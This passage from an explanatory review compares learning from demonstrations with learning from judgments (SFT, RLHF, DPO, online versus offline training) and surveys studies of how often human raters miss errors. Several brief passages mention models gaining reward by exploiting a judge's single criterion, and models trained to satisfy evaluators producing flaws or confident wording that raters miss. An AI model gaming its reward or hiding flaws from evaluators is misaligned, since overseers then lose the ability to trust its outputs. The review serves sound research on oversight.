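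LIMA also depended on judgments, because readers' votes helped to select more than half of its demonstrations. For the 400 Stack Exchange examples, the researchers chose questions with high scores and took the top answer only if its score was at least 10. They picked the 150 stories from among the most upvoted. In a separate test with 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the average rating that ChatGPT gave a model's answers by half a point on a six-point scale. Judgments can thus improve a model by determining which human answers it imitates, without a reward model or any samples from the policy.

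Zhou and colleagues found careful demonstrations laborious to write and doubted that the approach would scale. LIMA was also less reliable than commercial systems. Only 13 of its training demonstrations showed how to respond to harmful or malicious requests, and it answered safely in 6 of 10 test cases where the user's intent was malicious.

### When a program does the judging

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer, so developers can train a model by reinforcement learning without human judges. Experiments in these fields can compare demonstrations with judgments more exactly, and they bear on claim 2. They provide little evidence on claim 1, because a checker that is given the right answer avoids the main difficulty of evaluation, which is judging an answer without knowing the right one.

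*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) tested whether models could apply what they had learned after the rules changed. One task was GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model combines the values of four cards to reach a target such as 24. In training, a king counted as 10, so the model could reach 24 with a king, a 10 and two 2s by adding them. In the test, a king counted as 13, so the same cards required a different solution, such as 13 + 10 + 2 ÷ 2. The other task, V-IRL, was to find a route through city streets.

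Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rules, while SFT seemed to make the model memorize the original ones. The same was true when the appearance of the images changed. However, the models trained with reinforcement learning had first gone through SFT, which was necessary to make their output format stable. The result therefore supports adding rewards after imitation but doesn't show that rewards can replace demonstrations.

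A later study of models that process images and text, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), accepts that there is a gap in generalization and tries to close it by filtering the SFT data. Reinforcement learning does some filtering automatically, because a question the model always gets right or always gets wrong gives no reason to prefer one of its answers over another. If better-chosen demonstrations can produce the same benefit, the weakness comes partly from how the data is usually chosen and not from imitation itself.

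Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, got a very different result. They built a set of tasks in which a model has to diagnose a faulty training run from its settings and logs, then give the cause and the corrected settings. A program graded the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,200 perfect demonstrations, on the checker's rewards, or on both in turn. The two test sets contained hard tasks and variants unlike those used in training:

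| Training | Hard tasks | New variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Demonstrations only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |

Demonstrations raised the score on the hard tasks by 51.9 points, where a point is 0.01, and reinforcement learning without them raised it by 1.6. Sagtani and Garg's main test, which they fixed in writing before the full run, measured what reinforcement learning added after demonstrations. It added 0.22 points on 180 of the hard tasks, which could easily be due to chance, and 0.33 points on 168 of the new variants, which was barely statistically significant. This fits the finding that rewards help when conditions change, but the effect is tiny.

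They attribute the small gain to the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same task, here eight. If all eight score 0.5, the model learns nothing from them, even though each contains a mistake.

After SFT, many of the remaining errors seem to have been of this kind. The model's three test attempts all received the same score on 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not fully solved. Sagtani and Garg present the explanation as a hypothesis because they measured agreement among test answers, not among answers in the training groups. If they are right, training on judgments could do little to correct these errors, because the model almost never produced a better answer to reward.

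The experiment favored demonstrations in several ways. The program that generated the tasks also supplied the correct answers, so the demonstrations were perfect and took almost no effort to produce, whereas the case for judgments is strongest when good demonstrations are scarce. The reinforcement learning run was also short. It drew 960 tasks (60 steps of 16), fewer than the 1,200 in the training set, while SFT went through the whole set twice. Sagtani and Garg used one small model, one algorithm and a single training run for each condition, and they point out that more training or a larger model could change the result. They had a language model help run the study and draft the paper, and they personally checked the figures against the archived results.

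### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A model can score higher after reinforcement learning without being able to solve any new problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of its attempts and problem B in 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

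*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained with automatic checkers, mainly on mathematics and programming, could often solve a narrower range of problems as training continued. The base model could already produce the solutions they wrote. Results were similar across six popular algorithms. However, imitating a stronger model could introduce new ways of reasoning.

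This weakens the idea that judgments help a model surpass its teachers by giving it new abilities. A model might still surpass them by giving its best answers more reliably. If one in 50 of a base model's attempts at a proof is better than its teachers could write, and training raises this to one in two, the model becomes far more useful even though it could already write such a proof. A user of the base model would have to read about 50 attempts and recognize the good one.

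The finding is also limited to the methods of early 2025. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, in which the model works through problems in a planned order. In principle, this order could help because success on easier problems may make the model more likely to produce its first correct answers to harder ones, which can then earn rewards.

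### Demonstrations written by models

The argument that human writers' ability limits imitation assumes that humans write the demonstrations. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, so the limit is the stronger model's ability. The small model can outperform every human writer on a task if the stronger model does.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, reports that a smaller model learned more from R1's worked solutions (distillation) than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* also notes that distillation can produce better reasoning than reinforcement learning in relatively small models, although its benefits may not carry over as well to new conditions.

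This is a problem for any general claim that a model learns best from its own samples. The smaller model imitated R1's solutions without practicing on its own errors. Those solutions contained methods that it rarely or never found by itself, and their benefit seems to have outweighed whatever it lost by not practicing.

But the two sides didn't have equal resources. R1 was a much larger model, and its developers had already used a great deal of computing power to train it. A version called R1-Zero learned to reason without demonstrations, from rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages, so R1's training began with thousands of demonstrations before using rewards. Rewards therefore helped produce the demonstrations the smaller model learned from.

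People can also help a model write better demonstrations by criticizing its work. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), a language model wrote summaries, people described in words what was wrong with them, and the model wrote revised versions. The researchers used a scoring function to choose among the revisions, then fine-tuned a model on the chosen ones. Evaluators preferred this model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. When the two models were compared directly, evaluators preferred the one trained on revisions 57% of the time. The method used only 100 pieces of written feedback, each of which could explain a fault that a choice between two summaries would not identify.

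These results are close to the margin of error of about five percentage points, and the model only matched human writers. Even so, the people providing feedback didn't have to write a summary. Commenting required more of them than choosing between two outputs but less than writing a full demonstration, and it may suit many tasks better than either.

### Imitating a model's own best answers

A model can also supply its own demonstrations. For example, Meta fine-tuned the largest *Llama 2* model on its own highest-scoring answers. This amounts to REINFORCE with a weight of 1 for the selected answers and 0 for the rest.

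Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. If it writes eight answers, at least one is correct 57% of the time, so a perfect judge can select a correct answer that often. If fine-tuning then raised the model's own success rate to 57%, a second round of eight answers would contain a correct one 99.9% of the time. Real judges make mistakes and fine-tuning doesn't reproduce the selected answers exactly, so progress would be slower. Choosing the best of *N* samples also can't make an answer more than *N* times as likely as before.

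Stiennon and colleagues used selection without the fine-tuning step and compared it with reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the policy from the SFT model by the average of the log-ratio that appears in the RLHF penalty. For the best of *N* samples, this distance is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 1.2 for the best of 8 and 5.2 for the best of 512. Their final 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model had moved by 14. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers found the summaries about equally good, but reinforcement learning had moved the policy further. Selection is a gentler change, but it requires *N* samples for every answer the user sees. Fine-tuning on the selected answers avoids this expense, because the finished model needs to write only one.

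Training for both R1 and the *Llama 2* chat models combined the methods. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's developers sampled solutions from the model, selected the best, and used them, together with material on other subjects, for another round of SFT. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (a 2024 survey, since updated) gives the total as about 800,000 examples. A final stage of reinforcement learning added rewards based on preferences, because no simple rule can check qualities such as helpfulness.

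Meta's developers used only selection to train the first four versions of their RLHF model, and added PPO afterwards. Up to the third version, they fine-tuned each model only on answers selected from the version before it. The model improved overall, but some abilities deteriorated, and the third version was worse at writing rhyming poems. The developers solved this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

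## Experiments that vary the size of the gap

If judgments work well because recognizing a good output is easier than producing one, their advantage should shrink on tasks where the two are about equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tested a version of this prediction while studying why online preference training, in which a reward model scores fresh samples, beats offline training on the same human judgments. They argued that a reward model is easier to learn than a policy, then looked for tasks where this would no longer be true.

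### Two routes to the same policy

The success of online training is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the policy's samples add any information to the human comparisons. Training with a reward model should therefore work no better than training on the comparisons directly.

Swamy and colleagues' proof that the two kinds of training reach the same result relies on the fact that any policy can double as a reward model, if the reward for an output is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives it. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes

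$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(A \mid x) + \pi(B \mid x)}$$

A policy that writes A four times as often as B thus predicts that evaluators will prefer A 80% of the time. In its simplest form, offline training selects the policy whose predictions best fit the stored choices, while RLHF selects the reward model whose predictions fit them best. If every available reward model makes the same predictions as some available policy, and vice versa, both methods choose from the same set of predictions by the same criterion, so they arrive at the same predictions.

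RLHF turns its reward model into a policy by making each output's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its reward. Since the reward is the logarithm of a probability, this step recovers the policy that offline training already found.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, even if they cover very few of the possible outputs. With one more assumption, it extends to DPO, which also keeps the policy close to a reference policy, usually the SFT model. But because the result assumes perfect optimization, it doesn't show which fit a real neural network reaches first.

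### A controlled comparison

To see whether the two routes differ in practice, Swamy and colleagues used the Reddit posts and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' study. They trained models from Pythia, a family of openly released language models, in sizes from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same roughly 93,000 comparisons. Both were trained using DPO with identical settings, so a difference between algorithms could not explain the results.

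For online training, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the highest-ranked summary to the lowest-ranked one. The researchers sampled summaries only once, before training began, so this was a mild form of online training. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the finished models' summaries of 600 test posts.

Online training from the SFT model achieved a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline training. The difference stayed about the same when Swamy and colleagues used smaller fractions of the comparisons. Both methods took the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. A round of online training also improved a model already trained offline, without any new human judgments. To check that the gains didn't just come from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences, the researchers measured how well the models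 met the objective that both methods share, and the extra online round improved that too.

### Five other explanations

One explanation is that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves, which is close to claim 2. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* after testing several alternatives. They used four public comparison datasets and an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. Among policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model, the online ones were generally better.

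They also saved all the pairs generated during an online run and used them for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run exactly. Training on them in random order was little better than ordinary offline training on three of the four datasets, but it nearly matched online training on the fourth, which consisted of chatbot conversations. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm. The policy apparently benefited from seeing samples at about the stage of training when it would have generated them itself.

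Tang and colleagues trained the SFT model offline on pairs generated by a finished online policy. It improved only slightly, even though the policy was much better than the SFT model. Pairs that resembled the SFT model's own outputs worked better. This is good evidence for the practical side of claim 2, though no human judged the samples.

Swamy and colleagues object that the explanation lacks a mechanism, since one could in principle calculate the best policy from the reward model without drawing any samples. But this shows only that samples are logically unnecessary. Real training never does that ideal calculation, and samples may help approximate it.

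Another explanation is that the stored comparisons don't cover enough of the possible outputs. According to Swamy and colleagues, *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that offline methods such as DPO need broader coverage than online methods do. Without that coverage, offline training can fail to keep the policy close to the reference policy.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible outputs. Evaluators prefer the first to the second, and the reference policy never produces the third. DPO can fit this preference perfectly with a policy that produces the first output 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time, because no comparison involves the third. PPO avoids this policy because its penalty rules out any output the reference policy never produces.

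Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the difference but doubt that it fully explains it. Adding the missing penalty to DPO reduces the difference but does not eliminate it, and some offline methods do well with no reference policy at all. Their experiments also used the same form of penalty for both kinds of training.

Xu and colleagues argued that offline training might instead face a harder optimization problem, with more places to get stuck. However, they compared DPO with PPO, so the algorithms differed as well as the data. Swamy and colleagues used one algorithm throughout and still found an advantage for online training. They also considered whether extra samples could make the search easier without adding information, just as extra digits make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues already determine the answer. When they nearly tripled the number of posts used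 for online training, the win rate barely changed.

Another possible explanation is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The human comparisons in the main experiment involved summaries from many models. To test this, Swamy and colleagues built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. A round of online training still improved the offline-trained model, so varied data can't be the whole explanation.

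But when online training started from the SFT model in the same experiment, it did no better than offline training, which is awkward for Swamy and colleagues' own view. They found this unsurprising, since both methods were now learning from the SFT model's samples and differed mainly in who labeled them. But online training still used a reward model, and that alone gave it no advantage. Part of the original 10 to 12 points may have come from training on the model's own samples, as Tang and colleagues' results would suggest, though the change of labeler makes it hard to be sure.

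In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that fresh samples help most when the reference policy rarely produces the best outputs. In one task the reward favored very short answers, which were rare at first, and models learned faster and performed better when they sampled more often. In another task the reward favored answers of average length, which were already common, and sampling more often made little difference.

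According to Swamy and colleagues, this explanation assumes that reward models judge unfamiliar outputs better than policies do. They confirmed that a separate reward model predicted held-out human choices more accurately than a policy used as a reward model, and that it was better at picking the best of several new summaries. They didn't consider this a complete explanation, because it doesn't explain why two models with the same starting point and the same data should differ. Tajwar and colleagues' finding depends less on that assumption. It concerns how far the policy has to move from its usual behavior, and sampling along the way could help even if the reward model judged unfamiliar outputs no better than the policy.

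### A simple reward as a shortcut

Swamy and colleagues base their explanation on Ng and Russell's argument that a goal can be simpler than the behavior that achieves it. Suppose people prefer summaries that state the poster's problem and leave out the backstory. This rule is short, but a policy that follows it has to find the problem in each post and write about it. Many policies may fit a limited number of comparisons equally well, including one that has only learned to repeat phrases from the preferred summaries.

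Training a reward model first rules out many of these policies. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. If the reward model finds the simple rule, reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that score well under it, whereas offline training has to search among all policies, most of which don't correspond to any simple rule. The equivalence theorem doesn't account for this difference because it is about which functions the two models can represent, not which ones they learn easily.

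Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, offline training would match RLHF if developers could restrict it to policies that are best for some simple reward. The only way the researchers know to do this is to train a reward model first.

They also tested whether judging summaries is simpler for a network than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries about as well as reward models of the same size, and larger ones did no better. This suggests that judging a summary takes less capacity than writing one. Their theory also predicts that online training loses its advantage with enough comparisons, because the data would then determine the right policy directly. They saw no sign of this, but they think it would take far more data than they had.

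The theory predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two ways of removing this difference in complexity.

One experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. If an output is only one token long, a policy can score every option and choose by score, without planning ahead. Two-word summaries are close to this case. GPT-4o wrote pairs of them, chose the better of each pair and later judged the trained models. A round of online training raised the offline-trained model's win rate by only about 1%.

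They also made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To reproduce these scores perfectly, a reward model would have to know the reference summary for each post, and a policy with the same knowledge could write that summary out. Online training didn't improve the score. A second pass of offline training raised it slightly, so the model hadn't reached its limit.

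### Do these tests isolate the gap?

Both results fit the prediction, but the contrast is smaller than it might seem. The 10 to 12 points were online training's advantage over offline training when online training started from the SFT model. In both of these tests, it started from the offline-trained model, so the fair comparison is with the earlier improvement from that same starting point.

Two-word summaries differ from ordinary ones not only in difficulty but also in how much better one can be than another, which is less. The researchers also sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model pick its most probable token nearly every time, so many of the 25 samples for a post may have been identical. The reward model would then have had few distinct samples to compare, and online training would have had little to learn from, however large the gap. A longer task with an equally simple policy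 would be a better test because the samples could vary more.

ROUGE-L raises a different difficulty because a reward model has no access to the reference summary for a new post, so it can only estimate how many words a summary will share with it. Training against a poor judge shouldn't help much under any of the explanations. Tajwar and colleagues' finding could also account for the result. The reference summaries were probably similar to those the SFT model already produced, so high-scoring outputs may not have been rare enough for fresh samples to matter.

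People supplied the comparisons for the main experiment, but GPT-4o judged the final summaries. GPT-4o also filled every role in the two-word test, so that result includes no human judgments. Only the ROUGE-L scores were independent of GPT-4o, and they measure overlap with a reference rather than how useful a person would find a summary.

The most important limitation for claim 1 is that the experiments don't compare judgments with demonstrations, because the online and offline models both learned from judgments. The gap they vary is also between two neural networks' tasks, and a reward model may be easy to train because people consistently apply a simple rule, even if that rule is wrong. For example, if readers always prefer confident summaries, a network can learn that preference from few examples, and Swamy and colleagues' shortcut will lead quickly to confident summaries.

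### A judge that can't write

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove that a policy used as a reward model, as it is implicitly in DPO, can learn to rank outputs correctly without learning to generate the good ones. This challenges one version of Swamy and colleagues' explanation. They had found that such a policy ranks outputs less accurately than a separate reward model, and interpreted this as a result of the policy also having to learn the harder task of generating good outputs.

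The proof relies on how DPO defines the reward, which depends on how much more probable an output has become than it was under the reference policy. Suppose the correct answers to a question together start with a probability of one in a billion. If training makes each of them ten times as probable and makes no wrong answer more probable, the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. Yet it still produces a correct answer only once in 100 million attempts. In general, if correct answers must score at least δ higher than wrong ones, the total probability of correct answers need not grow by more than a factor of

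$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

where β is the constant that scales the reward.

Razin and colleagues confirmed this with the Hamiltonian cycle problem. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on pairs of proposed round trips, only one of which was valid. On new maps, the trained model picked the valid trip 99.3% of the time when used as a reward model, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. When asked to find a trip, the same model never produced a valid one.

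They argue instead that policies make poor reward models because they rely too much on particular words. In one test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, and then paraphrased the answers. Separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the policies were right only about 2% of the time. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which captures much of its meaning. A policy's score is computed from the probabilities of individual words, so training that favors "yes" can even lower the score of "sure".

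This is an alternative explanation of why online training works. If a separate reward model recognizes good summaries in new wording, it can score the policy's fresh samples sensibly, whether or not judging is simpler than writing. This might also explain the ROUGE-L result, since a judge that responds to meaning would lose its advantage on a measure that rewards exact words. Razin and colleagues didn't run the ROUGE-L experiment, however, and when the subject changed, for example from general conversation to mathematics or programming, policies used as reward models did as well as the separate reward models or better.

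Their proof does not refute the rest of Swamy and colleagues' explanation. A policy that can recognize a valid round trip but never find one is a bad policy, and a simple reward might still help reinforcement learning find a better one. Tang and colleagues observed a milder gap between recognizing good outputs and producing them. Their offline policies ranked stored pairs correctly up to about 70% of the time, whereas the online policies were right less than half the time but wrote better answers. Offline training can teach a policy to tell good outputs from bad ones without making it much better at writing good ones.

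### Gains that grow with model size

An experimenter can also change the model instead of the task. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write short stories, using only the models' own judgments as the training signal. A frozen copy of the original model compared eight stories at a time in pairs, and each story's reward depended on how many comparisons it won. Every 100 training steps, the researchers added a criterion for the judge to apply, so that the model being trained couldn't keep gaining reward by exploiting a single criterion.

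Researchers first measured the gap by asking models to choose the best of several of their own stories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to rate the chosen story above a single sample, and the advantage was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. Gains from training also grew with model size. After training, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat its untrained version 54.6% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter model did so 75.2% of the time.

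This trend would be expected if larger models have a larger gap to exploit. But larger models may also learn more from the same feedback, so comparing models by size doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. A Llama model with only 3 billion parameters also reached 76.4%. The figures depend, too, on language models' judgments of the finished stories. Motwani and colleagues asked people to judge only the 4-billion-parameter model. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, which supports the gain at that size but not the trend across sizes.

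## Studies of human judges: how well people evaluate what they could not write

Most of the experiments described so far relied on the judges' accuracy without testing it. Claim 1 is about what people can recognize, so testing it requires measuring how accurate the judges are before any model is trained on their judgments.

### Agreement and accuracy

RLHF projects usually report how often two judges give the same verdict (agreement) rather than how often a judge gives the right one (accuracy), because researchers can measure accuracy only if they know the right verdict.

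Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of answers. The correct answer is worded more confidently in 60 pairs and less confidently in 40. If both judges always choose the more confidently worded answer, they agree on all 100 pairs but are right on only 60. Adding a third judge with the same habit wouldn't reveal the 40 errors.

The rate at which judges agree limits how accurate they can be, because when two disagree about which answer is correct, one must be wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed about 73% of the time. If they were right whenever they agreed, their average accuracy was 86.5%, the highest possible. If their mistakes were independent, it was about 84%. If they shared mistakes, it could have been much lower, and the agreement rate would not show this. For matters of taste, such as which of two poems is more moving, there may be no right verdict to measure against.

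### How often annotators agree

Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labelers' choices between summaries matched the researchers' own. Agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the labeler and the difficulty of the pair, while guessing would have produced 50%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the overall rate as 77%.

Agreement among the researchers was little better. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, in which an imitation-trained model wrote one summary and the original poster wrote the other, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, in which the same RLHF model wrote both. This makes claims 1 and 2 awkward to combine, because according to claim 2, people should judge a policy's own samples, and people found those hardest to tell apart.

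Agreement rose to about 95% when the researchers discussed the pairs. Discussion may have revealed errors that one of them had missed, or the more persuasive researcher may have prevailed. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers had erred independently and the researchers had always been right, the majority would have matched them 81% of the time. The smaller gain suggests that labelers share some of their mistakes, although mistakes by the researchers would also reduce the gain.

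Developers can raise agreement by choosing whom to hire. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, OpenAI tended to reject applicants for the InstructGPT project who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if the labelers' job is to apply the researchers' standards, but a researcher who overlooks a kind of error will favor applicants who overlook it too.

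Some answers may not express a settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistencies were systematic, so collecting more answers wouldn't cancel them out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

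Experts can disagree too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who evaluated AI safety in mental health, attributes their disagreements to different clinical philosophies. If one therapist favors reassurance and another favors challenging the patient's beliefs, averaging their scores may reward an answer that neither would give.

Agreement also depends on the kind of error. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), annotators who had passed a qualification test looked for factual errors in summaries. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.56 for extrinsic errors, where a summary adds information that isn't in the source, but only 0.19 for intrinsic errors, where it distorts information that is. A reader can catch an invented name by searching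 the source for it, but a distorted claim uses names and facts from the source, so the reader has to check how they fit together.

### Confident answers and hidden errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found something close to the example of two judges who always prefer confidence. They had language models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions. In a hidden instruction, they told the models to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and unsure, except in a control condition. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

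| Hidden instruction | Answers in which workers marked a factual error | Answers in which researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. The researchers found errors in confident answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but the workers marked errors in confident answers less than a third as often. Even if every mark was correct, the workers caught only about 9% of the factual errors in confident answers (a false acceptance rate of about 91%), compared with 57% in cautious ones.

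These percentages are rough because the researchers checked only some of the answers, and they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The figures exclude refusals.

The way the researchers combined votes may also make individual workers look worse than they were. In their first experiment, four workers judged each answer and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. If each worker independently caught 30% of errors, this rule would count only about 22% of them. But the rule wouldn't explain why workers saw the fewest errors where there were the most.

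The workers had little time to check facts. They were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error. They agreed well about refusals, which are easy to spot, but less well about factual errors. In an earlier round, the agreement scores were 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

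Even the errors that workers noticed had limited influence on preferences. Hosking and colleagues asked a separate group to rate the overall quality of answers by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Ratings correlated strongly with how assertive an answer sounded (0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation), though assertiveness may have been more justified in better answers.

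First impressions seem to have affected the error marks too. When the researchers showed workers an answer to a different prompt, the workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in it, although an answer to the wrong question can be entirely true. Asking judges to check specific criteria therefore doesn't guarantee that they judge each one separately.

### Helping people find flaws

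If people miss errors because checking is laborious, a model could do some of the searching and leave people to verify what it finds. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a model on short human-written critiques, each describing a flaw. Labelers then listed the flaws in summaries, alone or with up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

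Labelers with assistance found about 50% more flaws. They criticized 78% of the model-written summaries, compared with 54% without assistance, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often omissions from the summary.

The labelers may have listed more flaws with assistance partly because they accepted bad suggestions. Saunders and colleagues therefore also had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Labelers found this flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with assistance. The writers judged about the same share of the critiques valid in both conditions, 73% without assistance and 71% with it.

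The 27% is troubling for claim 1, and the improvement only partly offsets it. Saunders and colleagues say the task wasn't very hard for people, and labelers from the same group wrote such summaries themselves. The evaluators had no time limit and were told to look for every possible flaw. If they had approved every summary whose hidden flaw they missed, their false acceptance rate would have been 73% alone and 55% with assistance. In the earlier example of a model that answers well 10% of the time, judging stopped being worthwhile at a rate of about 36%. Deliberately hidden flaws are harder to find than ordinary ones, but a model trained to satisfy evaluators may also produce flaws that they tend to miss.

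### Measuring the gap in a model

Saunders and colleagues also found a way to compare a single model's abilities to generate answers, discriminate between them and critique them. They measured each ability by the quality of the answers that resulted from it.

For generation, the model's answer is used as written. For discrimination, the model writes two answers and selects the one it rates less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, the model describes a flaw in each of the two answers, a person judges whether each criticism is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the answer with the less serious flaw is selected. People then compare the selected answer with one taken without selection.

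Generation scores 50% by definition. A perfect selector would score 75% if the two answers never tied. Half the time the first answer is better, so it is compared with itself, which counts as half a win. The other half of the time, the selector chooses the second answer and wins.

Discrimination beat generation except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The models could therefore tell their better answers from their worse ones to some extent. This is a generation–evaluation gap in the sense of claim 1, but in models rather than people. Critiques did worse than discrimination on summaries and a logic puzzle, but better on addition and reading comprehension. The shortfall on summaries didn't shrink in larger models.

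This shortfall matters because a person can use only what the model explains. A model may correctly rate an answer as poor without being able to identify why. Saunders and colleagues mention the less interesting possibility that the model detects a careless labeler's writing style and marks down the answer without detecting any particular flaw.

### Inserted bugs

OpenAI later applied the same idea to programming, where errors are easier to define. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that critiques code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to make sure an existing critic model missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers could then check whether a new reviewer or model found the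 inserted bugs.

The human reviewers came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data and had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language used. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and finally to the difficulty of the bugs.

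Fifty minutes is a long time to spend on code that was usually short. An evaluator who only has to choose between two programs may need less time, but one who chooses quickly can miss the bugs that a careful review is meant to find.

The models also reported more false alarms (imaginary bugs or trivial complaints) than people did, although CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. When reviewers could edit CriticGPT's critique, the result was about as thorough as the original and contained fewer false alarms, but still more than critiques people wrote without help. In the earlier formula, catching more bugs lowers the false acceptance rate, while a false alarm can lower the share of good answers that the judge approves. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between the two would train the best model, because finding out would require a separate round of RLHF for each one.

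OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second annotators rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and a convincing but mistaken critique could also lower a rating. Still, even the top rating from one annotator was weak evidence that an answer had no serious flaw.

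A harder test gave mostly negative results. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one of which passed the tests, and they could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, and critiques didn't help significantly. The critic was an early model about the size of GPT-4, so this is weak evidence about how much newer models could help. But the decline in people's own accuracy is a problem for claim 1, which matters most for problems that are too hard for them to solve.

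### When the assistant is wrong

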